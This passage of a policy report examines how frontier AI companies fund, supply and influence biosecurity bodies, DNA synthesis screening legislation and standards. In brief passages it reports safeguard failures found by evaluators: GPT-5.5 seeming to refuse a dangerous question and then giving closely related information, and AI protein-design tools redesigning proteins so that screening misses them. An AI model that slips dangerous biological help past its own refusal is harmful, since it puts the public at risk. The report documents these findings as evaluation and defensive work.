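| Legal authority | None over others, but they set the terms for using their own models | Can make laws and treaties, though a testing institute may have no powers of its own | None |
| Access to information | Models, unpublished tests and records of use | Intelligence, plus what developers share | Public models and papers, with more only by agreement |
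| Accountability | To owners, customers and the courts | To voters and courts in democracies, and to other states under treaties | To universities, funders and other researchers |
| Speed | Hours or days to ban a user or change a filter | Days for some tests, years for a treaty | Usually months for a study |
| Geographic reach | Users in many countries, but headquarters in very few | One country each, or nearly all through the BWC | Many countries, with very uneven access and funding |
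| Conflicting interests | Sales, trade secrets and rivalry with other developers | National advantage, military secrecy and unrelated disputes | Funding, continued access and sometimes national loyalty |

Comparing the companies' speed with that of governments is slightly unfair to governments, because a developer that bans a user is deciding only about its own service, while a treaty has to work for nearly every country. A developer would also be much slower if it needed all its competitors to agree, as the FMF's year of work on its information-sharing agreement suggests.

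The column for governments combines people with different powers. Diplomats at the BWC can negotiate commitments that bind states but have no access to the models, while the British testers have access but cannot order a company to do anything. If a government gave its institute legal powers over releases, the institute would depend less on the companies' consent, but the companies might volunteer less information because it could be used against them. The FMF makes this argument for keeping its own channel separate from regulators.

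The three groups also draw on many of the same people. Britain's institute recruits from OpenAI and Google because few others understand the models well enough, though it has trouble competing on pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up packages worth millions at AI companies, so they are less likely to have joined for the money. They may still share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to the industry.

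Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, forgoing a large gain as the company's value grew. The BWC's draft rules would not require an expert on the new committee to sell such a stake, but the expert would have to disclose it to the chair, who could then decide whether it mattered.

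## What the companies supply: model access, money and expertise

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to two thirds of the resources of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. That makes it harder for the lab to separate itself from the companies than it was for Ian Hogarth, who could sell his stake in Anthropic after joining the country's older AI Security Institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, the lab will use frontier AI to defend against biological threats. It will start by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

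### What each party promised the lab

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---:|
| UK government | Public funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and scientific models | None given |
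| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise | None given |

The government's headline figure of up to £300 million combines contributions that are hard to compare. Anthropic's share, for example, includes help from its staff, and the value of that help depends on who estimates it. Google DeepMind made the loosest commitment. Its scientists will work with the lab, but the company says only that it "will look to provide" access to its models.

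The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes that philanthropists will also contribute. A scientific advisory committee will draw on academia, industry and the third sector. The Cabinet Office promised further details later, but did not say whether employees of the lab's suppliers could join the committee or who would appoint the people who run the lab. The appointments matter more, since the committee can presumably only advise.

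Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years its £100 million would cover. The funding would come to about £33 million a year over three years, or £10 million a year over ten.

### Why credits are worth less than cash

A credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models or computers. The lab can spend cash on salaries, laboratory equipment or any company's software, but it can spend Anthropic's model credits only on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's compute is somewhat more flexible than model credits, because the lab may be able to run its own software on it, depending on OpenAI's terms.

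Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. If running a model cost a company 40% of what it charges customers (an invented figure), a gift of £100 million in credits would cost the company £40 million if the lab used them all. Unused credits would cost the company nothing.

The work of SecureBio, the American non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, suggests that cash may matter more than model credits for detecting outbreaks. SecureBio's Detection division sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, which can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because of the cost of consumables, such as flow cells for sequencing machines, and model credits cannot pay for these.

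The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, has given the division $17.2 million in cash. SecureBio plans to use it to get results three days after collecting a sample, instead of fourteen. It expects most of the improvement to come from better transport, automation and data processing rather than new research. If the British lab faces similar obstacles, its £100 million of public money could do more for detection than the £200 million from the companies.

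Credits should be more useful for designing vaccines and treatments, where scientists can use a model to sift evidence and choose candidates before testing anything. Money alone would not get the lab everything the companies are offering. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to approved users and warns in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that buying a subscription does not automatically give customers access.

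### How trusted access works

In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, the programme through which the British lab will get the company's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two routes to GPT-Rosalind. Teams anywhere in the world that build defensive tools can apply to use the model for free. Selected American government bodies and allied partners can request access for approved public health and biodefence work. A health ministry in a country that the United States does not consider an ally would probably have to try the first route.

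Applicants for free use must explain what they plan to do and how they will share the results, prevent misuse and control access to the model. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies can apply. OpenAI reviews the proposals itself. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says the company receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on the ones it rejects. A rejected laboratory may therefore never learn whether its security was too weak or its project did not interest the company.

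Successful applicants get a model with stronger biological abilities than OpenAI offers the public. OpenAI made the version called GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further, and the two are about equally capable outside biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. In a lower tier, vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work.

Even for approved users, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from an American executive order "or any successor U.S. government framework". A future American government could therefore change what a British or Indian scientist may do with the model without consulting Britain or India.

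OpenAI monitors how approved institutions use the model and can "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". It needs this power because someone could steal an account and use it while a long hearing took place. But "circumstances" is broad, and the plan doesn't mention a notice period or an appeal.

The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds tools for screening DNA orders, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up vaccine development. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is studying how AI could help its scientists choose and test medical countermeasures. Interest from such serious institutions is some evidence that the model is useful, but when OpenAI launched the programme, the partners mostly described what they hoped to do. Fourth Eon's co-founder, for example, was "excited to test" the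 model.

### Google DeepMind's partnerships

Google DeepMind relies less on a single model. In July 2026 it set out a joint bioresilience programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous 12 months with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The company did not name the partners in that announcement or put a value on its help, so the programme's size is hard to judge from the number alone. A partnership could be a national surveillance project or a few researchers with access to a model.

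The programme covers prevention, detection and response.

- For prevention, Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID, its method for putting hidden marks in AI-generated content, to biological sequences. DNA suppliers could then recognise potentially risky designs that came from AI.
- For detection, its AlphaEvolve agent can improve the algorithms that scientists use to analyse sequencing data, which would make outbreaks cheaper to track.
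- For response, it gives trusted researchers its latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic Labs has also set up a unit to use its drug design system during outbreaks.

The watermark could help with the AI-redesigned proteins that DNA screening still misses, but only if the designer used a tool that adds one, and someone planning an attack could download a tool that doesn't. The detection work has fewer drawbacks, because a better algorithm for reading sequencing data remains useful after the partnership ends if the partner can keep it.

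Google DeepMind also assesses the risk of its own programme, classing the arrangements as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said it would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, and that its models had not reached that level. OpenAI has treated some of its models as highly capable in biology since July 2025. The companies use different thresholds, so their classifications do not show that Google DeepMind's models are safer. A government that receives models from both would need its own way of comparing them.

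### SecureBio and its many clients

The companies supply some expertise directly, but they also buy it from the same small pool of specialists that governments and convening bodies use. The clearest example is SecureBio, whose AI team works for all three.

- AI developers license its tests and pay for some of its assessments of unreleased models. It has also given them training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used in building several frontier models.
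- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has given it several grants, including money from the AI Safety Fund.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has hired it for research and development on biological evaluations.
- The European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium that includes SecureBio to help it implement the EU AI Act. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones and measure how human experts perform.
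- NTI's working group on evaluation practice receives its technical input.

This overlap probably exists mainly because so few people can do the work. In Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, says that the AI programme began in response to demand from AI firms, and that all the frontier developers and all the major government AI agencies now work with it. Writing a useful test has also become harder as the models have improved. On one of SecureBio's newer tests, World Class Biology, human experts score under 15%, often because the answers depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for.

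A government that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would therefore lose some of the best testers. Because experts are scarce, organisations that seem separate also share people. Seth Donoughe, who ran SecureBio's AI team, has moved to RAND but remains a senior adviser to SecureBio. NTI's working group is drawing on RAND's guidance.

Still, SecureBio's evaluators have conflicts of interest. They face the usual pressure to stay on good terms with a funder, and they may have to judge a model whose safeguards their own colleagues helped to build, which would be a conflict even without any funding.

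The European contract brings industry-funded work into regulation. SecureBio (2026) plans to build the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's assessment framework. Nemesys Insights, another member of the six-organisation consortium, has also received money from the AI Safety Fund, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows. It is reasonable for the Commission to use a good test that already exists, but if companies and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic rely on the same evaluator, a mistake in its methods could mislead them all.

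SecureBio has rules to limit these problems. It accepts no payment that depends on the results and discloses in its public reports whether a developer paid. Developers can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have findings removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds some test questions from every outside organisation so it can check whether a model has merely learned the questions developers have seen.

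The OpenAI Foundation's grant strained these rules somewhat. SecureBio can spend the money only on detection, and its AI team has separate leaders and budgets. In April 2026, while the grant was still under discussion, that team assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published its concerns, including cases where the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question and then gave closely related information. This is good evidence that SecureBio did not soften its findings to win the grant, though a gradual drift towards leniency would be much harder to spot.

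Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has a stricter policy. It accepts payment for evaluations but refuses other grants and investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test. The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company, so this policy might not have prevented SecureBio's grant unless Apollo also applied it to affiliated foundations. Governments could do more than any such policy by paying for evaluations themselves and training more evaluators.

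### Who pays the convening bodies

Philanthropists have long been important funders of the organisations that bring the companies and biosecurity experts together. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NTI's biological programme $6 million in 2017 and another $8 million later. It then recommended a further $7.8 million over three years, as Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (2023)* records. These three grants total almost $22 million, and there were others. Coefficient Giving also funds SecureBio's AI team. People move between funders and convening bodies too. Jaime Yassif, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, later joined NTI.

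The clearest documented link between NTI's biological programme and an AI company is recent and small. In August 2026, the same month NTI launched its working group on evaluations, OpenAI announced grants to 14 organisations, including NTI. NTI will study whether the law allows people in different countries to securely share information about AI capabilities, biological risks and ways to reduce them. It will then design a basic system for sharing it.

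The 14 projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Semafor also gives up to $1 million as the total for credits, but Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reported that each organisation could receive that much. Nobody has published NTI's share, but an equal split would give it about $71,000 in cash.

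That is too little to make NTI dependent on OpenAI. The project's subject is more sensitive than the amount of money, because the work could affect what AI developers feel able to tell foreign governments and one another. Hayley Severance of NTI wants model developers and biosecurity experts to know the boundaries for these discussions. Clear boundaries would benefit OpenAI, but they would also benefit everyone else. NTI could settle most doubts by publishing the amount and terms of the funding.

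The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI incubated, also started with philanthropic money. Its donors include Founders Pledge and Sentinel Bio, neither of which is an AI company. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, helped launch IBBIS and has provided core funding. Sentinel Bio, which has also funded work by NTI and the FMF, supports an IBBIS consortium that works on defining dangerous DNA.

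That consortium had funding only until the end of 2026, according to Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026). Its main expense is paying people, so it needs cash, and an organisation in that position would find it hard to refuse a large donation from an AI company.

Such donations could soon become more common. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion in a year on areas that include life sciences and AI resilience. Its one grant to SecureBio was about four fifths the size of Open Philanthropy's three grants to NTI combined.

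### What defenders gain and what they risk

Defenders have strong reasons to accept the companies' help, because without it they would have to work with weaker models while some attackers used whatever they could download. Few AI developers have the scientists and facilities to turn a model's suggestions into something that protects people, but CEPI and national laboratories do.

The British government has also kept the new lab separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' safeguards and receives £120 million in the same package of measures. If OpenAI withdrew its credits from the lab over a bad test result, the institute would keep its own budget, but it would still need OpenAI's consent to test unreleased models.

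The separation is less complete for medicines. The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator on how to regulate drugs that AI helps to design. Google DeepMind's sister company designs such drugs, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery, so the lab may advise on rules for its own suppliers' products.

Dependence would be most dangerous during an outbreak. A lab that had built its detection software around one model could not switch to another immediately, because its scientists would have to check that the new model gave reliable results. Having several suppliers helps only if the lab tests the alternatives beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic are also both American, so a US government decision could interrupt access to both at once.

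The government could reduce these risks through its contracts with the companies. It could require them to give notice before withdrawing access, except in a security emergency, and to guarantee access during a declared outbreak. The contracts could also give the lab the right to publish unfavourable results about a supplier's model and to move its data and software elsewhere. The October announcement included none of these terms.

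## The companies' campaign for mandatory DNA synthesis screening

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging the US Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory. The requirement would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, or the machines that make them, not to AI developers.

### What the signatories want

Two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. They published it late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a reprint in a biotechnology magazine. The foundation's own copy, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is dated 4 June.

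The signatories want Congress to require sellers to check every order for sequences of concern and confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping. Makers of synthesis machines would have similar duties. Sellers would also keep records so investigators could trace a dangerous order that got past screening. The letter calls on Congress to act "this session" and suggests that states consider their own requirements.

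There were 69 signatories in the week of publication, according to the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026). Those 69 still make up the main list, but by December the organisers had added 58 "additional signatories", for a total of 127.

Only nine of the original 69 work for frontier AI developers. Three are from OpenAI, two each from Google and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. (Two more work for the OpenAI Foundation.) Amazon is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum with nobody on the list. The others include NTI's president, Christine Wormuth; David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design; a former secretary of the navy; and several people who often disagree with the AI companies, such as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

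Eight of the 69 signatories come from companies that make synthetic DNA: four from Twist Bioscience, three from Ansa Biotechnologies and one from ATUM. This is real but narrow support from the industry. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) names four companies that control much of the bulk market: IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Of these, only Twist's leaders signed. One IDT scientist is among the later names, and nobody from GenScript or Thermo Fisher is listed. But a company can support a law without signing a letter, and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

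### How screening works and who pays for it

*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, describes two common ways to check the sequence in an order. Software can compare it with a list of known dangerous sequences, but this produces many false alarms because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones. Or it can search a much larger database and flag the order only if its closest match is unique to a controlled organism or toxin.

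To check the customer, the supplier confirms who is ordering, looks for the name on lists of prohibited buyers and, for controlled pathogens, asks for evidence of a legitimate need. If either check raises a concern, staff contact the customer, then decide whether to ship the order, refuse it or report it.

Screening software is cheap, and several good tools are free. The main expense is staff. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper released with the letter, cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For a customer who orders once, the human check would therefore cost the supplier 7% to 20% of the order's price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

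Suppliers pay these costs first and presumably pass some on to their customers. Customers also lose time. Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and scientists, and nearly all said the biggest cost came from not knowing what counted as good enough screening. Suppliers didn't know how much to spend, and scientists didn't know which orders a supplier would flag or what paperwork would then satisfy it. A clear legal standard could make screening cheaper for both.

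Philanthropists pay for some of the free tools, and governments would pay for inspections. A British analysis that both papers cite estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mostly by making pandemics and other incidents less likely. Any such estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is. AI developers would pay nothing under the letter's proposals unless they chose to donate.

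### Why voluntary screening leaves a gap

Suppliers pay for screening, but the public gets most of the benefit. A supplier that skips the checks saves money and keeps customers who dislike delays. It has also had little to fear so far, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. If a careful supplier refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try a less careful one. Sentinel Bio staff report in their strategy paper that a supplier shipped a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to their shared office without asking any questions.

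Nobody knows what share of synthetic DNA orders goes unscreened. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate of 20%. But EBRC wrote in 2022 that the true share was unknown, and that the industry's own consortium estimated its members had about 80% of global capacity. The 20% estimate may be little more than the capacity outside the consortium. The true share could be lower, because some companies outside the consortium do screen, or higher, because some companies that claimed to screen did it badly in tests described in the Institute for Progress paper.

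The same paper models how an attacker would fare as more suppliers screened. Going from 10% to 20% coverage made almost no difference, because the attacker could easily find a supplier that didn't screen. The benefits grew quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. The paper proposes a target of more than 80% of suppliers by 2030, a level that two decades of voluntary effort have not reached. The model assumes that an attacker can't easily tell who screens, so the paper warns against publishing lists of the companies that do.

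### The industry's code of 2009

In 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The US government still had no guidance for DNA suppliers when two groups of companies drafted rival screening codes in 2009. That year, five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

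The IGSC's code stayed in use and spread to more companies. The consortium had 23 members by 2022 and 40, in ten countries, by 2025, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a talk by the Twist executive who now chairs its board (Diggans, 2025). The code showed that companies could screen on an industrial scale, and it gave governments a starting point.

Its enforcement was much weaker. A company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but EBRC found that nobody was required to test it again. Competition then gave members a reason to screen less. Every flagged order takes up skilled staff time, which is wasted if the customer buys the same sequence from a company that doesn't check. A supplier that lowered its standards would save money, and its competitors might never find out.

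A 2022 California bill would have given this private code legal force by requiring the state university system to buy synthetic DNA only from IGSC members. The year before, the legislature had passed a broader bill under which the state health department would have certified suppliers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem.

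The federal government moved slowly too. It left its 2010 guidance unchanged for more than a decade. In 2024 it issued a framework that tied screening to federal research money but let suppliers certify their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

The precedent is mixed for AI developers. An industry can write a useful standard before officials are ready, but competing companies are unlikely to enforce it well.

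### Weaknesses in the screening software

Mandatory screening is only as effective as the software used to do it. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* that AI protein design tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening tools missed them ("Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools").

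Before publishing details of the flaw, the team worked with the makers of screening tools on patches, so the paper could report results for both the original and the patched software. The team also controlled access to its sensitive data. Full publication would have helped other scientists check the work, but also anyone trying to evade screening. Even after the patches, the tools missed some redesigned proteins.

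How much this matters depends on whether the redesigned proteins still work. In laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, similar redesigns did not reliably keep their function, according to the Institute for Progress paper. The paper therefore ranks AI-enabled evasion below the simpler problem of suppliers that don't screen at all, from which an attacker can buy without needing a redesigned protein.

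The ranking may not hold for long. On 6 November 2026, five months after the letter, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, warned that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches, linking to SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also warned that scientists can now assemble long sequences from much shorter pieces, so checking gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. Sentinel Bio still backs mandatory screening but is prepared to give it lower priority if technology makes it less effective.

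### What became of the bill

The letter's organisers hoped to help the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar sponsored. AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a legislative tracker, dates the bill's introduction to 29 January 2026, though some news reports give a February date. OpenAI publicly supports the bill.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Department of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States. The department would keep a list of dangerous sequences and create a system for spotting orders that a customer had split among several suppliers. Inspectors would place test orders at random intervals. Despite the letter's title, the bill does not expressly require sellers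 to keep records, though inspectors could hardly do their job without them.

The signatories had asked Congress to pass the bill that session, but it did not. A bipartisan companion bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. In mid-November, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

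A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further. The House passed it in July 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would support voluntary standards for screening. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

On 5 November the White House separately issued the policy that Trump had ordered in 2025. The order came a year before the letter, so the AI companies can't claim much credit for it. The table compares the policy with the Senate bill.

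| | White House policy, November 2026 | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis equipment to people in the US |
| Records | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years | No express requirement |
| Testing | NIST verifies screening software and tests suppliers | Audits and random test orders |
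| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Status | In force by stages, fully from October 2027 | Pending |

The policy goes well beyond the self-certification of 2024. A benchtop synthesizer, which prints DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, will have to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and suppliers that serve only those customers can carry on as before. A list of certified suppliers would help federally funded scientists comply, but it would also help anyone seeking to avoid screening work out which suppliers to try, as the Institute for Progress paper warned. A law covering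 the whole market would largely avoid this problem.

Several scientists see further limits, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but objects that it exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, since the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who signed the letter, doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

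Opponents of a mandate argue that any list of dangerous sequences is subjective and that the costs could burden small companies, Quartz reports. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the main challenges for screening policy. Here, that could mean established suppliers welcoming rules that new ones could not afford to follow.

Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely. The big suppliers already have a large advantage from economies of scale, free software keeps the cost of screening down, and small specialist firms often work so closely with their customers that they know what each order is for. The argument is fairly convincing for sequence checks, but less so for customer checks done by hand, because a small company has fewer orders to spread the cost over. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation,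 which campaigns for the legislation.

### Rules for another industry

An obvious criticism of the AI companies is that they asked Congress to regulate another industry. The letter cites progress in AI as the reason for urgency, but it contains no request that developers test models, report results or restrict access. The Senate bill places no duties on AI developers either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes the danger as one that "their own technology has helped create".

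The request looks less generous given the difference in resources between AI companies and DNA suppliers. Hovde and colleagues put the entire American DNA synthesis market at $1.6 billion in 2024, not much more than the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation alone has promised to spend in a year. AI companies that want suppliers to do more could help pay for it.

There are good answers to the criticism. Scientists were worried about mail-order DNA long before chatbots existed, and the case for screening doesn't depend on AI companies. Responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked for a mandate because it would stop their competitors from undercutting them. A letter on one subject is also easier to agree on. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Many of the signatories would probably not have signed the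 letter if it had also proposed rules for AI models.

The breadth of support is strong evidence that screening is a sensible policy, but weaker evidence that 69 people reached that view separately, because some of the biosecurity signatories have close ties. Joshua Monrad, for example, co-founded Sentinel Bio, co-wrote the strategy paper, signed the letter and, according to the Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad* page, advises the OpenAI Foundation. Sentinel Bio has also funded Fourth Eon, a screening company whose co-founder signed the letter. By the strategy paper's count, fewer than 50 people work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, and such ties are not improper in so small a field.

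The letter is also weak evidence of whether AI companies would accept rules for themselves, because it is easy to support a bill that places no burden on them. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is better evidence, but it is ambiguous because the companies wanted federal oversight and went ahead without it.

A more serious worry is that Congress might pass a screening law and consider the problem solved, though there is little sign of this so far. The Senate bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy. Wormuth wrote after signing that screening should not be the only safeguard, and named managed access as another. *Deterrence by Resilience*, the report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), covers oversight of general-purpose AI models, biological data and biological AI tools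 as well as DNA screening. In June, NSCEB tracked a provision in the annual defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying AI models that do not fit a new framework for biological risk.

Three weeks after the letter's publication, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted it to the White House science office, then asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology, a question the signatories had left out.

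The two subjects are hard to separate because better AI models can weaken the screening that their developers want Congress to require. A law could require developers to warn NIST when pre-release tests suggest that a model would help users get past the screening, so that suppliers have time to patch their software before release. NIST will be testing that software anyway, and the Microsoft team has already shown that an AI company and the screening industry can fix such a flaw together.

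## How far the companies shape the standards that bind them

An AI company that helps to write a test, pays for it and then passes it has had some influence over the result. Influence alone does not amount to regulatory capture, though critics often call it that. Researchers studying AI companies have found much more evidence of influence than of capture.

### What counts as capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because they keep new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Rules that are too weak can therefore also be a sign of capture. Under this definition,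 AI companies' support for mandatory DNA screening isn't capture if the screening is in the public interest, even if it also benefits the companies.

Harm to the public is hard to establish because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Harm is a little easier to establish in biosecurity, since almost everyone wants to prevent a deliberate epidemic, but people still disagree about how much useful research to give up to prevent one.

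*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture, all of which frontier AI meets: rapid innovation, a large gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

The companies could influence biosecurity standards in five main ways. For each, the table gives one observation that would suggest capture and one that would count against it.

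| Route | What would point to capture | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Groups drop subjects that would be costly for the companies, although other members raised them | Groups take up subjects that the companies would prefer to avoid |
| Holding the information | A company withholds a result that would have led to a stricter rule | Outsiders with their own access to the model reach the same conclusions as the company |
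| Funding the experts | Evaluators with industry money report milder results than others do for the same model | Funded evaluators publish damaging results |
| Moving staff between bodies | Officials soften a rule and then join a company that benefits | Former employees find as many faults with their old company's models as with others |
| Drafting the text | A company asks for weaker wording and the next draft contains it | The final text includes duties that the companies opposed |

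Some evidence on capture is already available in biosecurity, and it is mixed. Two facts count against capture. SecureBio published its concerns about GPT-5.5 while the OpenAI Foundation was considering giving it a grant. Britain's AI Security Institute recruits from OpenAI and Google, yet it found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested.

The companies' influence over the agenda is harder to judge, because the AIxBio Global Forum's focus on specialised biological tools suits the frontier developers but is also sensible. Their influence through control of information is the hardest to judge, because outsiders rarely learn that a company has withheld something.

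### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, along with a current and a former congressional staffer. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 of the interviews described agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to influence AI policy. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

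Even so, most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up.

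These numbers reflect what a small group of experts worried about, which may differ from what companies were doing. The researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts and showed people a list of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most. The list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before the AIxBio Global Forum first met.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the supply of information more directly, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. These findings suggest that companies were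 not overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Their evidence is good but limited, because a company that can brief officials in private has less need to cite papers in a public letter. They also could not count test results that companies never disclosed, which matter more in biology than in most fields. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

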